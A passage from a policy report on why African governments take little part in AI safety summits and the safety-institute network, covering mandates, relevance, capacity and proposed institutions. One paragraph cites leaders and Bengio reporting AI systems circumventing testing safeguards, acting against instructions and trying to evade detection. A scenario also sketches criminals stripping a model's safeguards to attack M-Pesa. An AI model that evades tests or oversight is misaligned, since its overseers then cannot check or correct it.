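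Kenya could obtain at least an informal mandate without any change to the network's membership. It could circulate the agenda to other African governments, collect their comments and send them a report. The Africa AI Council is one possible channel. Its Kenyan member is William Kabogo, the ICT minister, while Thigo's office holds the network seat, so the two offices would have to cooperate. The national AI centres that the Peace and Security Council wants to connect could be a more technical channel.

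### Is the AU absent because it lacks a mandate?

The explanation is attractive because the AU differs so clearly from the EU in this respect. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. An organisation needs authority from its member states to take a position in their name.
2. African states have not given the AU that authority for the summits or the network.
3. Without such authority, either the hosts do not invite an organisation or it chooses not to take part.
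4. The AU has therefore been absent because it lacks a mandate.

An organisation needs authority to make commitments for its members. The AU lacked that authority at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, which took place before the member states adopted the strategy. Since July 2024 it has had partial authority, because the Commission now has a general instruction to lead Africa's participation. It still has no common position on AI and no known authority to sign for all 55 states.

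The argument is weak because it assumes that an organization needs a mandate to take part. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union attended the Bletchley Park summit, though neither could commit its members to a policy on frontier AI. The AU Commission signed in Paris with no known vote authorizing it to do so. It could also have come to Bletchley Park as an expert adviser, since the hosts had room for an AU human rights body in that role. This weakens the possible reply that the OECD came for its expertise, while the AU's value to a host would be political.

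If a lack of authority explained the AU's absences, the AU should have been at least as likely to sign in New Delhi as in Paris. Between the two summits it gained an advisory group and a champion for AI, and the Commission kept the authority it had under the strategy. Yet the AU signed in Paris and was missing in New Delhi. India's format, which also left out most other international organisations, better explains that absence.

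The lack of a mandate explains why the African states at the summits have not acted jointly. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had no African text to defend at Bletchley Park or in Seoul. The AU Commission could sign for itself in Paris, but not for its members. An AU official with a mandate could have asked for changes on behalf of 55 governments, which a host would have found harder to ignore than a request from one government. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a better test of this argument if the common position is ready by then.

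Member states could create the missing mandate, as they did for cyberspace law, and in Kigali they agreed quickly on AI when the subject was investment. They may be slow to agree on a common position because the work is difficult, because the AU's departments are short of staff, or because few African governments consider the summits important enough to press for one.

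## Relevance: whether frontier risks matter to African governments

African governments may take little part in the summits because they don't consider frontier risk their problem. On this view, the few countries that build the most capable models should deal with the dangers, and African governments have more urgent harms to handle, such as election disinformation and lost jobs. Their officials have limited time, so working on engineered pathogens or models that escape human control would leave less of it for those harms. A sensible African government would then stay away from the summits, or attend only to seek investment.

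Nearer harms are probably more urgent for most African governments, but the case for setting frontier risks aside is weaker. Frontier models can do damage far from where companies build them, and some work protects people from both kinds of harm. In September 2026, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa also signed a call for stricter controls on frontier AI than any summit had agreed, which is hard to square with the view that these risks don't matter to African governments.

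### Who builds the models and who is exposed

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written by the British research organisation GovAI shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, argues against small meetings but first sets out the case for them: small groups of similar countries agree faster, and because a few countries produce most of the cutting-edge AI used worldwide, perhaps "only a small group of countries need to coordinate" to reduce the risks.

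A government short of money could reasonably leave it to others to find and fix dangerous capabilities in AI models, and still benefit. If an American company discovers before release that its model can help someone design a pathogen, and fixes the problem, people in Lagos are safer whether or not a Nigerian official was involved.

However, the argument is about who can reduce the risk, not who would suffer from it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argued that countries that build no advanced models could suffer most. It described six threats from AI that matches or surpasses people at economically valuable tasks: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and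 mass death caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

Most of these threats would work through weaknesses that a country already has. Companies that moved office work to poorer countries because labour was cheap could automate it and bring it home. Foreign governments that already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan could one day supply AI weapons. A ruler could use AI agents to monitor opponents continuously if courts and regulators are too weak to stop him. In each case, the damage depends on conditions in the place where people use the system, so a country with no AI company could be more exposed than the United States.

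Only part of this case concerns frontier risk as the first summits understood it. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control clearly qualify, but lost export jobs and the spread of Western values through chatbots belong to AI safety in the broad sense. An African minister could accept most of the paper and still doubt that a summit on frontier risk was the right place to discuss it. The December 2024 paper also relied heavily on forecasts, describing systems that experts expected within five to ten years.

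Some of the evidence now comes from actual incidents. Leaders from five continents wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that they had recently "seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Two days later Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, told a meeting of the UN Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He said that individual countries could not contain these risks (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the same meeting about biological weapons and loss of control.

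There are also reasons not to leave all the work to the countries that build the models. Their testers may miss failures that matter elsewhere. In the network's exercise on AI agents, for example, both models handled openly malicious requests less safely in Kiswahili than in English. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, also argued that companies could exploit gaps between national rules if governments in the Global South are left out. This is a reasonable concern about how companies deploy their products, but it matters less for whether a model can design a pathogen, because that ability doesn't depend on Kenyan law.

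A government can accept that it is exposed to frontier AI risks and still doubt that it can do anything about them. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) asked whether Global South countries can influence the governance of catastrophic AI risk. The 2024 paper bluntly described the limits of acting alone. People can get round a national ban on a chatbot with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may be in another country. The paper therefore advised governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press companies and Western governments while the systems are still in development.

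That advice makes sense, but diplomacy, though the best option available, could still achieve little. An African government that stays away may have concluded that frontier risk is serious but that taking part would change nothing.

### A cyberattack on a mobile money system

The difference between building a model and suffering from it is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a criminal group outside Africa wants to shut down a mobile money system such as Kenya's M-Pesa and demand a ransom. The attack might go like this:

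1. The group downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. Developers acknowledged this risk in November 2026 when they signed the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.
2. It runs many copies of the model at once to search for flaws in the software of the mobile operator and the banks connected to it. Abungu and colleagues expected AI to make attacks faster and larger in just this way.
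3. One copy finds a flaw before the operator's engineers do, and the group uses it to lock the payment records.
4. Customers cannot pay for food or bus fares, and shopkeepers cannot restock. People in the country where the company trained the model may notice nothing.
5. The Kenyan government tries to work out who did it. AI can make attacks harder to trace, and the group, the developer and the computers running the model may be in three different countries.

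Different people could prevent or limit the harm at each step. The developer has most control over the first step, since it decides whether to release a model that others can modify. The operator can reduce the risk at the third by finding and repairing flaws quickly, and the government can prepare for the fourth by making sure people have another way to pay. Little of this requires Kenya to have a frontier AI company.

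Kenya would, however, need to hear about the danger in time. At the Security Council meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. Receiving such warnings is a strong reason to take part, though a more modest one than helping to decide how companies build their models.

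A biological attack would be even less likely to stay in one country. Abungu and colleagues worried that AI could give non-experts step-by-step directions for designing and testing a weapon. They were writing about armed conflict, but a contagious pathogen released in Europe or Asia could reach African cities even if no one had targeted them.

Neither example shows how likely such an attack is. A finance minister choosing whether to fund a malaria programme or an AI testing team needs some idea of that probability and of how much the team would reduce it, but nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence.

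### The harms that come first in Africa

In *AI in the Global South*, published on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Okolo (2023) made an early case for more immediate priorities. Okolo pointed to poor internet access and electricity supply, and urged governments to invest in local researchers and digital skills. A government that cannot reliably power its hospitals has an obvious reason to put electricity before frontier AI.

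African commentators still make similar arguments. In *AI Governance Must Rise Above Cold War Thinking* (2026), an allAfrica opinion piece favourable to China, Elijah Mwangi wrote that Africa needed affordable technology, computing capacity, skills and research partnerships. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, rejected the idea that countries should wait until they had built up their digital capacity. AI tools already affect decisions in education, health care and finance, so waiting would mean living with decisions that others had made.

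*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account of the harms. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, defined AI safety in terms of threats to both people and the environment. They adopted the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) and illustrated them with African cases.

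Much of the malicious use they described involves politics or money. AI-altered audio clips circulated during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Ghanaian fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as people's relatives and ask for mobile money. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, which alarmed activists because of the government's human rights record.

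AI models often malfunction because they were trained mostly on Western data. Segun and colleagues cited a test in which facial recognition software had an error rate of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. Meta's automated moderation failed to catch some of the hate speech that spread during the war in Tigray. Better coverage of African languages would help, but Segun and colleagues warned that companies might support only the most profitable ones, creating a new hierarchy among them.

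Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society, even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended. AI could replace many entry-level jobs in digital work and outsourced business services. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and outsourced business services contribute about $200 million to Ghana's economy. Data centres need water, and nearly 230 million people in Africa already face water scarcity. Discarded hardware adds to the electronic waste at dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Accra, and only 11 African countries had a law or policy on such waste.

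The paper makes a convincing case that these harms are real and that some have already occurred. It is less useful for ranking them against frontier risk, because it doesn't compare how likely or severe they are. It also covers so much that some of its evidence is weak. The rumours that led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo spread without AI. The figure of about 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024 does not show how many attacks succeeded.

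Frontier risk gets relatively little space. A passage headed "militarization, abuse and loss of control" mostly concerns drones, mercenaries and extremist groups, including the danger that such groups could hijack AI-enabled weapons. It does not discuss models escaping their developers' control. The section on cybercrime is closer to the summits' concerns because it warns that AI programming tools can find flaws in poorly protected government websites and hack into them.

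Segun and colleagues still wanted African experts involved in the science of reducing the risks of frontier models, which they called "universal", though unequally distributed. Cecil Abungu, a lead author of the 2024 paper, was one of their co-authors. The two papers emphasise different harms, but both argue that African governments should take part.

### What surveys show about African opinion

Surveys have measured how people feel about AI in general more than how they rank its dangers. Abungu and colleagues cited a 2023 study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They thought the same was probably true in much of the Global South. But South Africa was the only African country they named from the study, and it is richer and better connected than most of the continent.

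High public trust could leave people more open to manipulation, as the paper argued, and so make AI more dangerous. It could also mean that voters put little pressure on ministers to worry about AI, which would help explain why few governments treat frontier risk as a priority. The study was not about officials and is now three years old, so it cannot show which effect matters more.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a better guide to what governments have done. According to Segun and colleagues, it recorded activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability" by governments or other organisations in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Kenya was the only country with government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. The index came out in 2024, so it misses recent activity.

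The result is some evidence against the idea that African governments neglect frontier risk because they are busy with nearer harms from AI. If they were, more than 11 countries would probably have done something about the safety and reliability of AI. Some of the other 30 may have worked on related matters such as data protection, which the index covers separately. But a simpler explanation is that AI safety of any kind was a low priority for most governments, behind poverty, conflict and public services. Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that long-standing problems consume much of these countries' attention and resources.

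### Whether frontier risk takes attention from nearer harms

Time could be short both on the agendas of international meetings and for officials at home. Segun and colleagues were worried about the agendas, fearing that if powerful states concentrated on the technical side of AI safety, global talks would overlook social and economic effects that matter more to Africa.

The summits do suggest that the two concerns compete for space on the agenda, but frontier risk is the one that lost it. It had already dropped out of the closing documents by the time the paper came out in 2025. This was not inevitable, since the call that African presidents signed in September 2026 covers both concerns on a single page.

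At home, how much work on frontier risks competes with work on present harms depends on the task. A team that tests whether AI agents will commit fraud in Kiswahili could use the same skills to test for more dangerous behaviour, and Kenya's evaluators have worked on fraud and cybersecurity in the same exercise. An office that receives warnings about cyberattacks can deal with both a mobile money scam and an automated attack on a bank. But expertise in biological weapons is of little use against electronic waste, and a small ministry might have to choose which to work on.

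The people most concerned about nearer harms have not treated frontier risk as a competing concern. Okolo later helped write the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote a proposal for African work on AI safety. Stephanie Kasaon, one of the Kenyan evaluators in the network's exercises, co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Mwangi's article put access first but also praised China's latest framework for managing AI risks. These are only a few individuals, and AI experts are more likely than a finance minister to want more attention for all AI issues. Still, if the two concerns competed severely for attention, some of these experts would probably object.

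### Children's safety and frontier risk in 2026

If African governments stayed away from frontier risk because they found it irrelevant, they should have been noticeably more interested in nearer harms. In 2026, governments produced four agreements across the two subjects. Three were specifically about AI, and the fourth treated it as one of many threats to children.

| Agreement | Main subject | States | African states | African share |
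|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Children's Rights, July | Children's safety from AI | 18 | Kenya, Morocco | 11% |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Frontier risk | 20 | Kenya, South Africa | 10% |
| Paris Call (Paris Declaration on AI safety and security), November | Frontier risk | 9 | Sierra Leone | 11% |
| Children First Declaration, November | Children's rights in general | More than 50 | Number not reported | Unknown |

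Kenya, France and Spain chaired the launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection, which deals with the effects of AI on children. The coalition began in Geneva on 7 July, during the first UN dialogue on AI governance, and its members include UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups, according to allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* (2026). The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists emotional dependence on AI, inappropriate content and effects on children's mental development among the coalition's concerns.

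These dangers are as relevant in Nairobi as in Paris, and countries did not need a laboratory to join. The coalition also based its work on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which more countries have ratified than any other human rights treaty. Yet only two of its 18 founding states were African, the same share as at Bletchley Park. Other African governments may not have been asked to join, but the subject alone was clearly not enough to make them do so.

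The Children First Declaration attracted much broader support at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November. More than 50 countries and five international organisations backed it, according to ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026), a news agency report in a Paraguayan newspaper. The five countries it named were Spain, Mexico, Brazil, Costa Rica and Honduras. President Bassirou Diomaye Faye of Senegal spoke at the summit where the declaration was launched, but his speech does not show that Senegal signed it.

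The declaration also covers much more than AI. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) begins with the almost five million children who die each year before the age of five. It discusses hunger, displacement, stillbirths and birth registration, and describes unsafe digital environments as one danger among many. In the remarks reported by allAfrica's *Protection de l'enfance* (2026), Faye called for more money and better coordination to protect children, and said that they often suffer most from wars they did not choose. Far more states backed the declaration than the nine that signed that week's text on frontier risk. But an African government could have signed the declaration for reasons that had nothing to do with chatbots, so the difference is weak evidence that AI safety for children attracts more support.

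The call of 21 September is harder to reconcile with the view that frontier risk is irrelevant to Africa. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed it as presidents. They asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models become dangerously capable. South Africa had not attended the Bletchley Park summit or endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was far less demanding.

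Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission supporting the statement. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, including two from Finland and the Commission's president, so it represents 20 countries. African states make up about a tenth of either count. The statement was still open to other leaders, so more may have joined.

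Its wording may help explain why the two African presidents, Ruto and Ramaphosa, signed. The leaders promised to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The two presidents may have cared more about these promises than about loss of control. If so, African leaders will support strict rules on frontier AI when the same text offers them something they need.

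Kenya's initiative also seems to combine the two senses of safety. On 17 September, four days before the call came out, Capital FM reported that Kenya was working on a declaration on AI safety with Australia, the United Kingdom and others. The subject had gained momentum after Ruto and Macron discussed it, including the safety of children, at the France-Africa Summit in Nairobi. Thigo, the technology envoy, may have meant the September call, which Kenya and Australia signed, but the United Kingdom is not on the Finnish president's list and the call does not mention children. The declaration does not match the coalition either, because neither Australia nor the United Kingdom is among its founders. Kenya may have been preparing a separate text, or the plan may have changed.

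African states made up between 10 and 11 per cent of the signatories to each of the three agreements on AI, whether the subject was children or frontier risk, though one more African signature on any of them would have raised that share by at least four percentage points. Kenya was the only African state to sign more than one. Morocco signed only an agreement on children, while South Africa and Sierra Leone each signed only an agreement on frontier risk. This is too little evidence to show that African governments favour both subjects equally, but it does not support the idea that they favour nearer harms.

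The difference between safety of any kind and development is much larger. In Kigali, 52 African states signed a declaration about investment, computing and skills. The subject cannot explain the whole difference, because Rwanda's role as host surely helped and African organisations collected the signatures. But the difference suggests that priorities matter, and that the important choice for most governments is between making AI safer and getting more of it. Priorities may matter more for spending than for signing. Ruto could sign the September call at almost no cost, while a Kenyan team able to check whether companies were keeping their promises would need salaries, computing power and access to the models every year.

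## Capacity: what taking part requires, and proposals for an African safety institute

African governments have few trained evaluators, little computing power and no known access to unreleased models, which largely explains why they have contributed so little to testing. These shortages explain much less about why most have not signed the summits' documents or joined the network, since neither step has required a government to test anything.

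### What a government needs

Skilled people are probably the scarcest requirement. A team needs staff who can design and run tests, as well as specialists in each kind of harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, studies cyberattacks, the manipulation of users, the strength of safeguards and whether models could copy themselves without permission. Kenya has four named evaluators. Diaspora experts, universities and civil society groups do much of the African work on AI safety, according to Segun and colleagues, so a ministry would have to hire from them or train its own staff.

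The computing power a team needs depends on the model. To test one that a company keeps on its own computers, the team sends prompts over the internet and pays for each use, or accepts free credits, as Masakhane did from OpenAI. To test a model that anyone can download, the team has to buy or rent chips. Tests of agents cost more because one task can involve many steps, and evaluators should repeat each task several times.

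Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres. Segun and colleagues argued that this shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. But the shortage hinders training a frontier model much more than testing one, and a team with a modest budget can rent the computing power it needs for testing from abroad.

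To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the company's agreement as well as money. The British institute tests leading systems before release and works closely with their developers, so its findings can still affect what a company releases. A company has less reason to give early access to a government with no record of testing, and each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic covers evaluation, but there is no public sign that this includes unreleased models.

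Taking part also requires staff with time to attend meetings and read drafts. Between July and November 2026, governments had three agreements on AI to consider, while the network finished one set of guidance and planned another. Kenya follows all this through an envoy's office that has many other duties. A ministry with only one or two people working on AI would have to ignore most of it.

### A large institute and a small one

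The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and more than £15 million to award in grants. In October 2026 the British finance ministry promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that exchange rate, the institute's yearly budget is about $89 million.

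The cost of keeping up has risen quickly. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed the British institute's funding as £100 million until 2030. At its current rate of spending, the institute would use up that amount in about eighteen months.

The American institute was much smaller at the time, with $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. It still chaired the network's first meeting and helped to lead the pilot exercise, so a small institute can contribute a good deal. But its staff worked inside NIST, an established standards agency, in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and a team of the same size in Accra would have neither advantage.

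Even an institute of that size would be a large commitment for one African government. Rwanda earmarked about $76.5 million for the first five years of its national AI policy, or roughly $15 million a year for everything from skills to infrastructure. An institute costing $10 million a year would take two-thirds of that. Salaries would be lower in Kigali than in Washington, but renting chips would cost no less.

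If all 54 African states shared the cost equally, each would pay less than $200,000 a year. If governments and investors ever provide the $60 billion they announced in Kigali for the Africa AI Fund, the institute would need one six-thousandth of it each year. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle to a continental institute than agreeing who pays, where it is based and whom it answers to.

### What the 26.8 per cent figure measures

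Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8 per cent) showed "any concrete activity" on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, according to Segun and colleagues. The index's researchers examined 19 areas of policy in 138 countries. They looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, such as strategies and laws; government actions; and work by non-state groups. One kind was enough, so a country could be among the 11 because of a single university project, even if its government had done nothing.

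Calling some of the evidence "concrete" is also generous. The Kenyan framework that Segun and colleagues described is a statement of government intent in the country's Digital Masterplan, calling for a future AI plan and more research on making systems safe.

The researchers gathered their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, so their figure cannot show how governments responded to the summits. It misses the policy framework that South Africa published in 2024 and the work of Kenya's evaluators. It also leaves out 13 of the 54 African states. The continental share would have been 20 per cent if none of those 13 had been active, and 44 per cent if all of them had.

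The figure also doesn't measure capacity. A country would count as active if a strategy included a paragraph on AI safety, but excellent computer scientists wouldn't make it count as active without visible work on the subject. The index is better evidence of priorities. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in this area, so its governments and civil society groups were, on average, doing less than those elsewhere before the summits began.

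The paper also lists an AI safety summit in Kenya in 2024, between those in Seoul and Paris. No other source is known to confirm that meeting, and it was not part of the official series. The paper separately mentions that Kenya hosted a regional consultation on military AI, which may explain the mistake.

### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues proposed five steps for governments, funders and universities:

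1. Base AI rules on human rights, with legal protection for the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
2. Establish an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI and its risks through schools, free online courses and campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for AI-driven threats, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security.

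The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and suggest policies. It would set up local teams for particular problems, such as the manipulation of public opinion, and promote African priorities abroad. It would also aim to obtain enough advanced computing power to evaluate frontier models, and its value for frontier risk would depend on achieving this. Otherwise it would mostly test African systems, which are rarely the ones the network is concerned about.

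The plan does not specify who would found the institute or appoint its director. These choices could affect whether it can join the network, whose members are governments and the EU, acting through their own institutes or mandated offices. An African institute run by a charity could do excellent research and still have no claim to a seat.

The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, and alert journalists, peacebuilders and officials. It could reduce violence during an election but also help a government find its critics. The same paper describes a reported Nigerian request for access to Twitter's systems so that officials could delete posts. The human rights rules in the first step would have to be in place before monitoring began.

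The language tests carry less of this risk and would help the network sooner. AfroBench mainly measures how well models perform in African languages. A similar set of safety tests would let evaluators check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hausa or Amharic.

Segun and colleagues wanted to turn the annual conference proposed in the AU's strategy into a permanent forum, led by the AU Commission and with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on incidents and governance gaps, write model regulations, and work with bodies such as Interpol on cross-border threats.

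The forum would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. This is the most promising part of the proposal, because a company can easily refuse one small government that asks for tests in its languages before a release, but would find it harder to refuse 55 governments. To bargain for them all, however, the forum would need the common position that the AU has yet to finish.

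### A task force under the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek and colleagues were more concerned with speed. They noted that recommendations for building national AI governance allowed 12 to 24 months or longer, while models were improving much faster. They proposed a temporary working group to advise the Africa AI Council and help it set up a permanent regional task force. The pooled experts could then protect countries that were still writing their own strategies.

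The task force would check that models already in use met its safety standards and would give governments research on how AI risks might appear in their countries. It would also help governments build national testing units and, as those units matured, become a forum for them to exchange methods. Wiaterek and colleagues suggested building on existing groups. They left open which institution should host the task force and how independent it should be.

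| Proposal | Cost | Authority | Route into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute | No estimate | Depends on its founders | Needs a mandate from a government or the AU |
| Yearly AU forum | No estimate | AU Commission leads; all 55 member states take part | None of its own, though it could choose a delegate |
| Regional task force | No estimate; described as saving resources | The Africa AI Council can only recommend | The working group would speak for the council abroad |

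The forum would probably be the cheapest, because it needs a small secretariat and no laboratory, but it would produce no test results. The task force could start sooner than the institute by borrowing people. But if a popular chatbot failed its standards, the Africa AI Council could not order the company to change the chatbot or a government to restrict it. The task force could publish the result, which is roughly what the British institute can do, but the British institute has a government behind it and usually sees the model first.

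Neither paper proposes a shared or rotating African seat in the network. The closest proposal is the working group that would represent the Africa AI Council. The EU's membership is a precedent for a regional seat, and the network launched without a formal entry procedure, so its members could presumably admit an AU body.

A seat that rotated among countries would avoid the need for a continental institution but would be poorly suited to technical work. If Kenya, Ghana and Morocco each held it for two years, each would have to assemble a team of evaluators, then give up the seat just as the team had learned the other members' methods. A permanent African team under a rotating chair would work better, though it again raises the question of who would pay for it.

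### What exists by December 2026

Eswatini, which has signed none of the four summits' documents, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The country's standards authority runs the centre with AICE Africa, which provides AI governance expertise and trains staff. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, said that AI sovereignty requires institutions able to "evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on", according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

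For now, the centre is mostly preparing to do this. It will begin with the standards authority's own operations, including an AI platform for certification and inspection work, and later offer training and services to industry. The testing laboratory, still a proposal, would assess AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. Certification will have to wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

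The standards the centre plans to use also suggest that its focus is not frontier risk. According to allAfrica, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing their risks. An auditor could use them to check whether a bank supervises its loan software properly, but not to find out whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

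Still, a standards agency is a reasonable home for a testing body, as NIST has shown, and Eswatini's arguably fits the network's description of a government-mandated office. The centre's partners plan a summit on AI safety and standards in Mbabane in July 2027, which will be a good time to check whether the laboratory has staff.

South Africa has a research centre closer to the summits' concerns. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened on 28 September 2025, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and several of his co-authors work. Its aims include studying the effects of advanced AI and testing ways to reduce the risks, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025).

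The hub belongs to a group of twelve AI laboratories at African public universities and is the first of them to specialise in policy and governance. IDRC, a Canadian development research agency, and the British foreign ministry fund the group. Canada and Britain are both in the network, so the hub may have informal contacts with members even though South Africa is not a member. The hub also depends on foreign money, like much of the AI research in Kenya.

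Several smaller groups could supply staff for a regional body. Wiaterek and colleagues named Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. ILINA published a critical assessment of the safety proposals in the AU's strategy in September 2024. Stephanie Kasaon, one of Kenya's four evaluators, listed the AI Action Lab as her affiliation in the paper by Segun and colleagues, so Kenya seems to have already drawn on this community.

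### South Africa's withdrawn institute

South Africa came closest to creating a national safety institute through government policy. Its cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026. The draft proposed a National AI Safety Institute alongside a commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson, according to TechCentral. It also proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, modelled on the country's fund for road accidents.

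The proposal lasted sixteen days after publication. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, after readers found that it cited sources that did not exist. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) reported that at least six of the 67 references were fabricated, apparently by an AI tool whose output nobody had checked properly. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for public comments.

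*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a new draft should reach the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief its members. It is not yet known whether the new version will keep the institute.

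### Does lack of capacity explain low engagement?

Kenya's entry is the clearest evidence that a government can join the network without an institute. But Kenya's limited capacity probably affected what it could do as a member, since it relied on Singapore to run the fraud tasks that its own team had designed.

South Africa, unlike Kenya, is not a member of the network, although its universities have run their own tests of language models and it has a hub for AI safety research. The network may never have invited South Africa, and South Africa may never have asked to join. A shortage of researchers is unlikely to be the reason, since Kenya needed so few. South Africa's unfinished domestic policy also did not stop President Ramaphosa from signing the call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, five months after his minister withdrew the draft.

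South Africa's difficulty seems to be turning expertise into government policy. The country had people who could have checked 67 references. It is still investing in skills, and *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November it was preparing an AI talent centre with China. More graduates will help only if a ministry hires some of them to test models.

Egypt is a weaker test, because a government can have an AI policy without having people who can evaluate frontier models. Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zambia have all adopted national AI policies or strategies. Rwanda signed at all four summits, Egypt and Mauritius signed at one each, and Zambia never signed. None of the four is in the network. If the ability to produce a national AI policy led governments to take part in this diplomacy, their records should be more alike.

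A shortage of officials also poorly explains who signed the declaration in New Delhi. Gambia and Seychelles, Africa's least populous country, endorsed it, while Nigeria and South Africa, which have far larger governments, did not. A shortage may still have kept some ministries away, particularly if the text reached them late. But it cannot have been decisive in general, because the smallest states would then have been the least likely to sign.

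Capacity also depends partly on earlier choices. A government that considers frontier risk unimportant will not hire evaluators and so will lack them later. The low level of activity recorded in the Global Index suggests that this happened in many countries, though poverty limits the choice much more in some than in others. Membership of the network could in principle give a government a reason to hire, but Kenya's small team is the only African example so far.

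Scarce resources should, if anything, make African states more willing to act together, since a shared institute would cost each state little. But someone has to draft the institute's rules, settle the contributions and persuade dozens of finance ministries to pay them. Within the AU, that work would fall to departments that already divide AI policy among themselves. African states may need a few officials with the time and authority to negotiate an agreement before they need any evaluators or chips.

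## Choice of forum: summits by invitation against the United Nations

A government with only a few officials working on AI has to choose which meetings they attend. The host of an AI safety summit decides whom to invite, while all 193 UN member states, 54 of them African, have a seat in the General Assembly. A few African governments have done more on AI at the UN than at the summits. A preference for the UN may therefore explain some of Africa's low engagement with the summits. It cannot explain the low engagement with the first two, because their hosts probably invited very few African governments and the UN did not establish its scientific panel and dialogue on AI until August 2025.

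### What a guaranteed seat is worth

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so a large group of states can win there even if none of them has an AI company. Nearly every African state belongs to the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of developing countries with 134 members. The coalition makes up 69 per cent of the Assembly, slightly more than the two-thirds majority required for the Assembly's most important decisions. States usually try to agree on AI without a vote, but the prospect of losing one gives those outside the G77 a reason to compromise. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did not have this leverage at Bletchley Park, where they were three of the 28 signatories.

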